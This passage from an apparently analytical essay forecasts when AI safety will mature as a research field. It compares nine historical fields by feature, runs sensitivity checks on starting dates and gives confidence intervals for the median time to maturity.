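| Molecular nanotechnology | Foresight Institute, 1986 | Not reached | 40 so far |
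| Cryonics | Alcor, 1972 | Not reached | 54 so far |

If we treat the three unfinished fields as slower than all the others, the median time to maturity is 35 years. Among the six that succeeded it is 26.5 years, so leaving out the unfinished fields would make maturity look 8.5 years closer. An HIV vaccine approved next year would lower the overall median to 33 years.

Three failures out of nine probably still understates how often fields fail. Linköping University describes a study of 22 areas of the life sciences from 1750 onward, which found that money and attention went to areas where competition for academic jobs was already most intense. An unusual field is therefore more likely to stay poor, and historians are less likely to write about it.

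Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used an algorithm to sort 189,000 physics papers into 50 topics instead of choosing famous cases. In 22 of them (44%), most researchers eventually became closely linked through joint papers, whereas seven of the eight fields in the earlier hand-picked sample had become connected.

Some of that gap comes from missing data. When Citron and Way used a fuller database, ten more topics formed large networks, which could raise the share to 64%. They also note that a field can be well established without its groups writing papers together. Even so, a forecaster who starts from hand-picked fields should expect the true success rate to be lower than the rate in the sample.

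### Comparing by feature

The next table scores the nine fields on the five features. Each feature is again at least roughly true of AI safety. Several scores are debatable, especially those for molecular biology.

| Field | Built on purpose | Private donors paid first | No agreed methods at the start | Needed owners' permission | Quick tests | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 15 |
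| Law and economics | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 16 |
| Nuclear risk analysis | Yes | No | No | No | No | 20 |
| Neoliberalism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 33 |
| Molecular biology | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 35 |
| Boiler safety | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 41 |
| HIV vaccines | Yes | No | No | No | No | Not reached |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not reached |
| Cryonics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not reached |

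The medians by feature are:

| Feature | Median with it | Median without it |
|---|---|---|
| Built on purpose | 33 years (7 fields) | 38 years (2 fields) |
| Private donors paid first | 34 years (6) | 41 years (3) |
| No agreed methods at the start | 38 years (6) | 20 years (3) |
| Needed owners' permission | 41 years (1) | 34 years (8) |
| Quick tests | 38 years (2) | 33 years (7) |

Agreement on methods makes the biggest difference, at 18 years. A real effect is plausible, because lawyers could borrow methods from economics and nuclear engineers could borrow them from statistics. But only three fields had such agreement. If we picked three of the nine fields at random, their median would be 20 years or less 23% of the time. Since we compared five features, finding one gap this large is not surprising.

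Fields with quick tests seem to mature more slowly than other fields, contrary to what the history of technology suggests. This is probably because "adoption" means different things for different fields. A medical school can require an ethics course without evidence that it improves doctors' behaviour, whereas a drug regulator requires proof that insulin works. The two fields with quick tests are also the only two that nobody set out to build, so we can't separate the effects of those two features using these nine cases.

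No field matches AI safety on all five features. Four match on the first three, which are purpose, private donors and a lack of agreed methods. Bioethics took 15 years to mature and neoliberalism took 33, while cryonics and molecular nanotechnology never matured. A forecast based on only these four cases gives AI safety an even chance of never maturing.

### Changing the cases and the dates

Dropping any one field moves the median only a little, to between 34 and 38 years. The starting dates matter more. If we start law and economics with the early work at Chicago (1946), neoliberalism with its first meeting (1938) and molecular biology with the Rockefeller programme (1933), the median rises to 44 years.

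AI safety's own starting date matters even more. It could be 2000, the Singularity Institute's first year, or 2016, when Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened and experiments on real systems were becoming common.

| Comparison | Median | Counting from 2000 | Counting from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields with agreed methods | 20 years | 2020 | 2036 |
| Successful fields only | 26.5 years | 2026–27 | 2042–43 |
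| All nine fields | 35 years | 2035 | 2051 |
| Any one field dropped | 34–38 years | 2034–38 | 2050–54 |
| Fields without agreed methods | 38 years | 2038 | 2054 |
| Earlier starts for three fields | 44 years | 2044 | 2060 |

The forecast in the column for 2000 is too optimistic because it leaves out the 26 years that have already passed. If AI safety has not matured in that time, it can no longer mature as fast as bioethics, law and economics, or nuclear risk analysis did. Of the six fields that had not matured after 26 years, three matured by year 41 and three still have not, which suggests an even chance that AI safety will mature by 2041. If the count starts in 2016, only ten years have passed, and none of the nine fields matured that quickly, so the forecast stays at 2051. The gap between the two forecasts shrinks from 16 years to 10.

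All these dates assume that AI safety has not already reached the milestone. Whether it has depends on how strict the milestone is. The industry's adoption of RLHF, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT in 2022, could count by the standard applied to bioethics. That was 22 years after the first starting date and six after the second. AI safety has not reached a stricter milestone, such as a regulator accepting a safety test as good evidence that a highly capable model will behave well.

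The dates also assume that research continues at its historical pace, which AI systems that do research may change.

Nine fields are enough to disprove a sweeping claim, such as that demanding fields always need at least 30 years, but too few to support a precise forecast. If they were a random sample of all fields, the 96% confidence interval for the median time to maturity would run from 16 years to "not reached", and the interval for the share of fields that ever mature would run from about 35% to 88%. The real uncertainty is larger because the sample isn't random.
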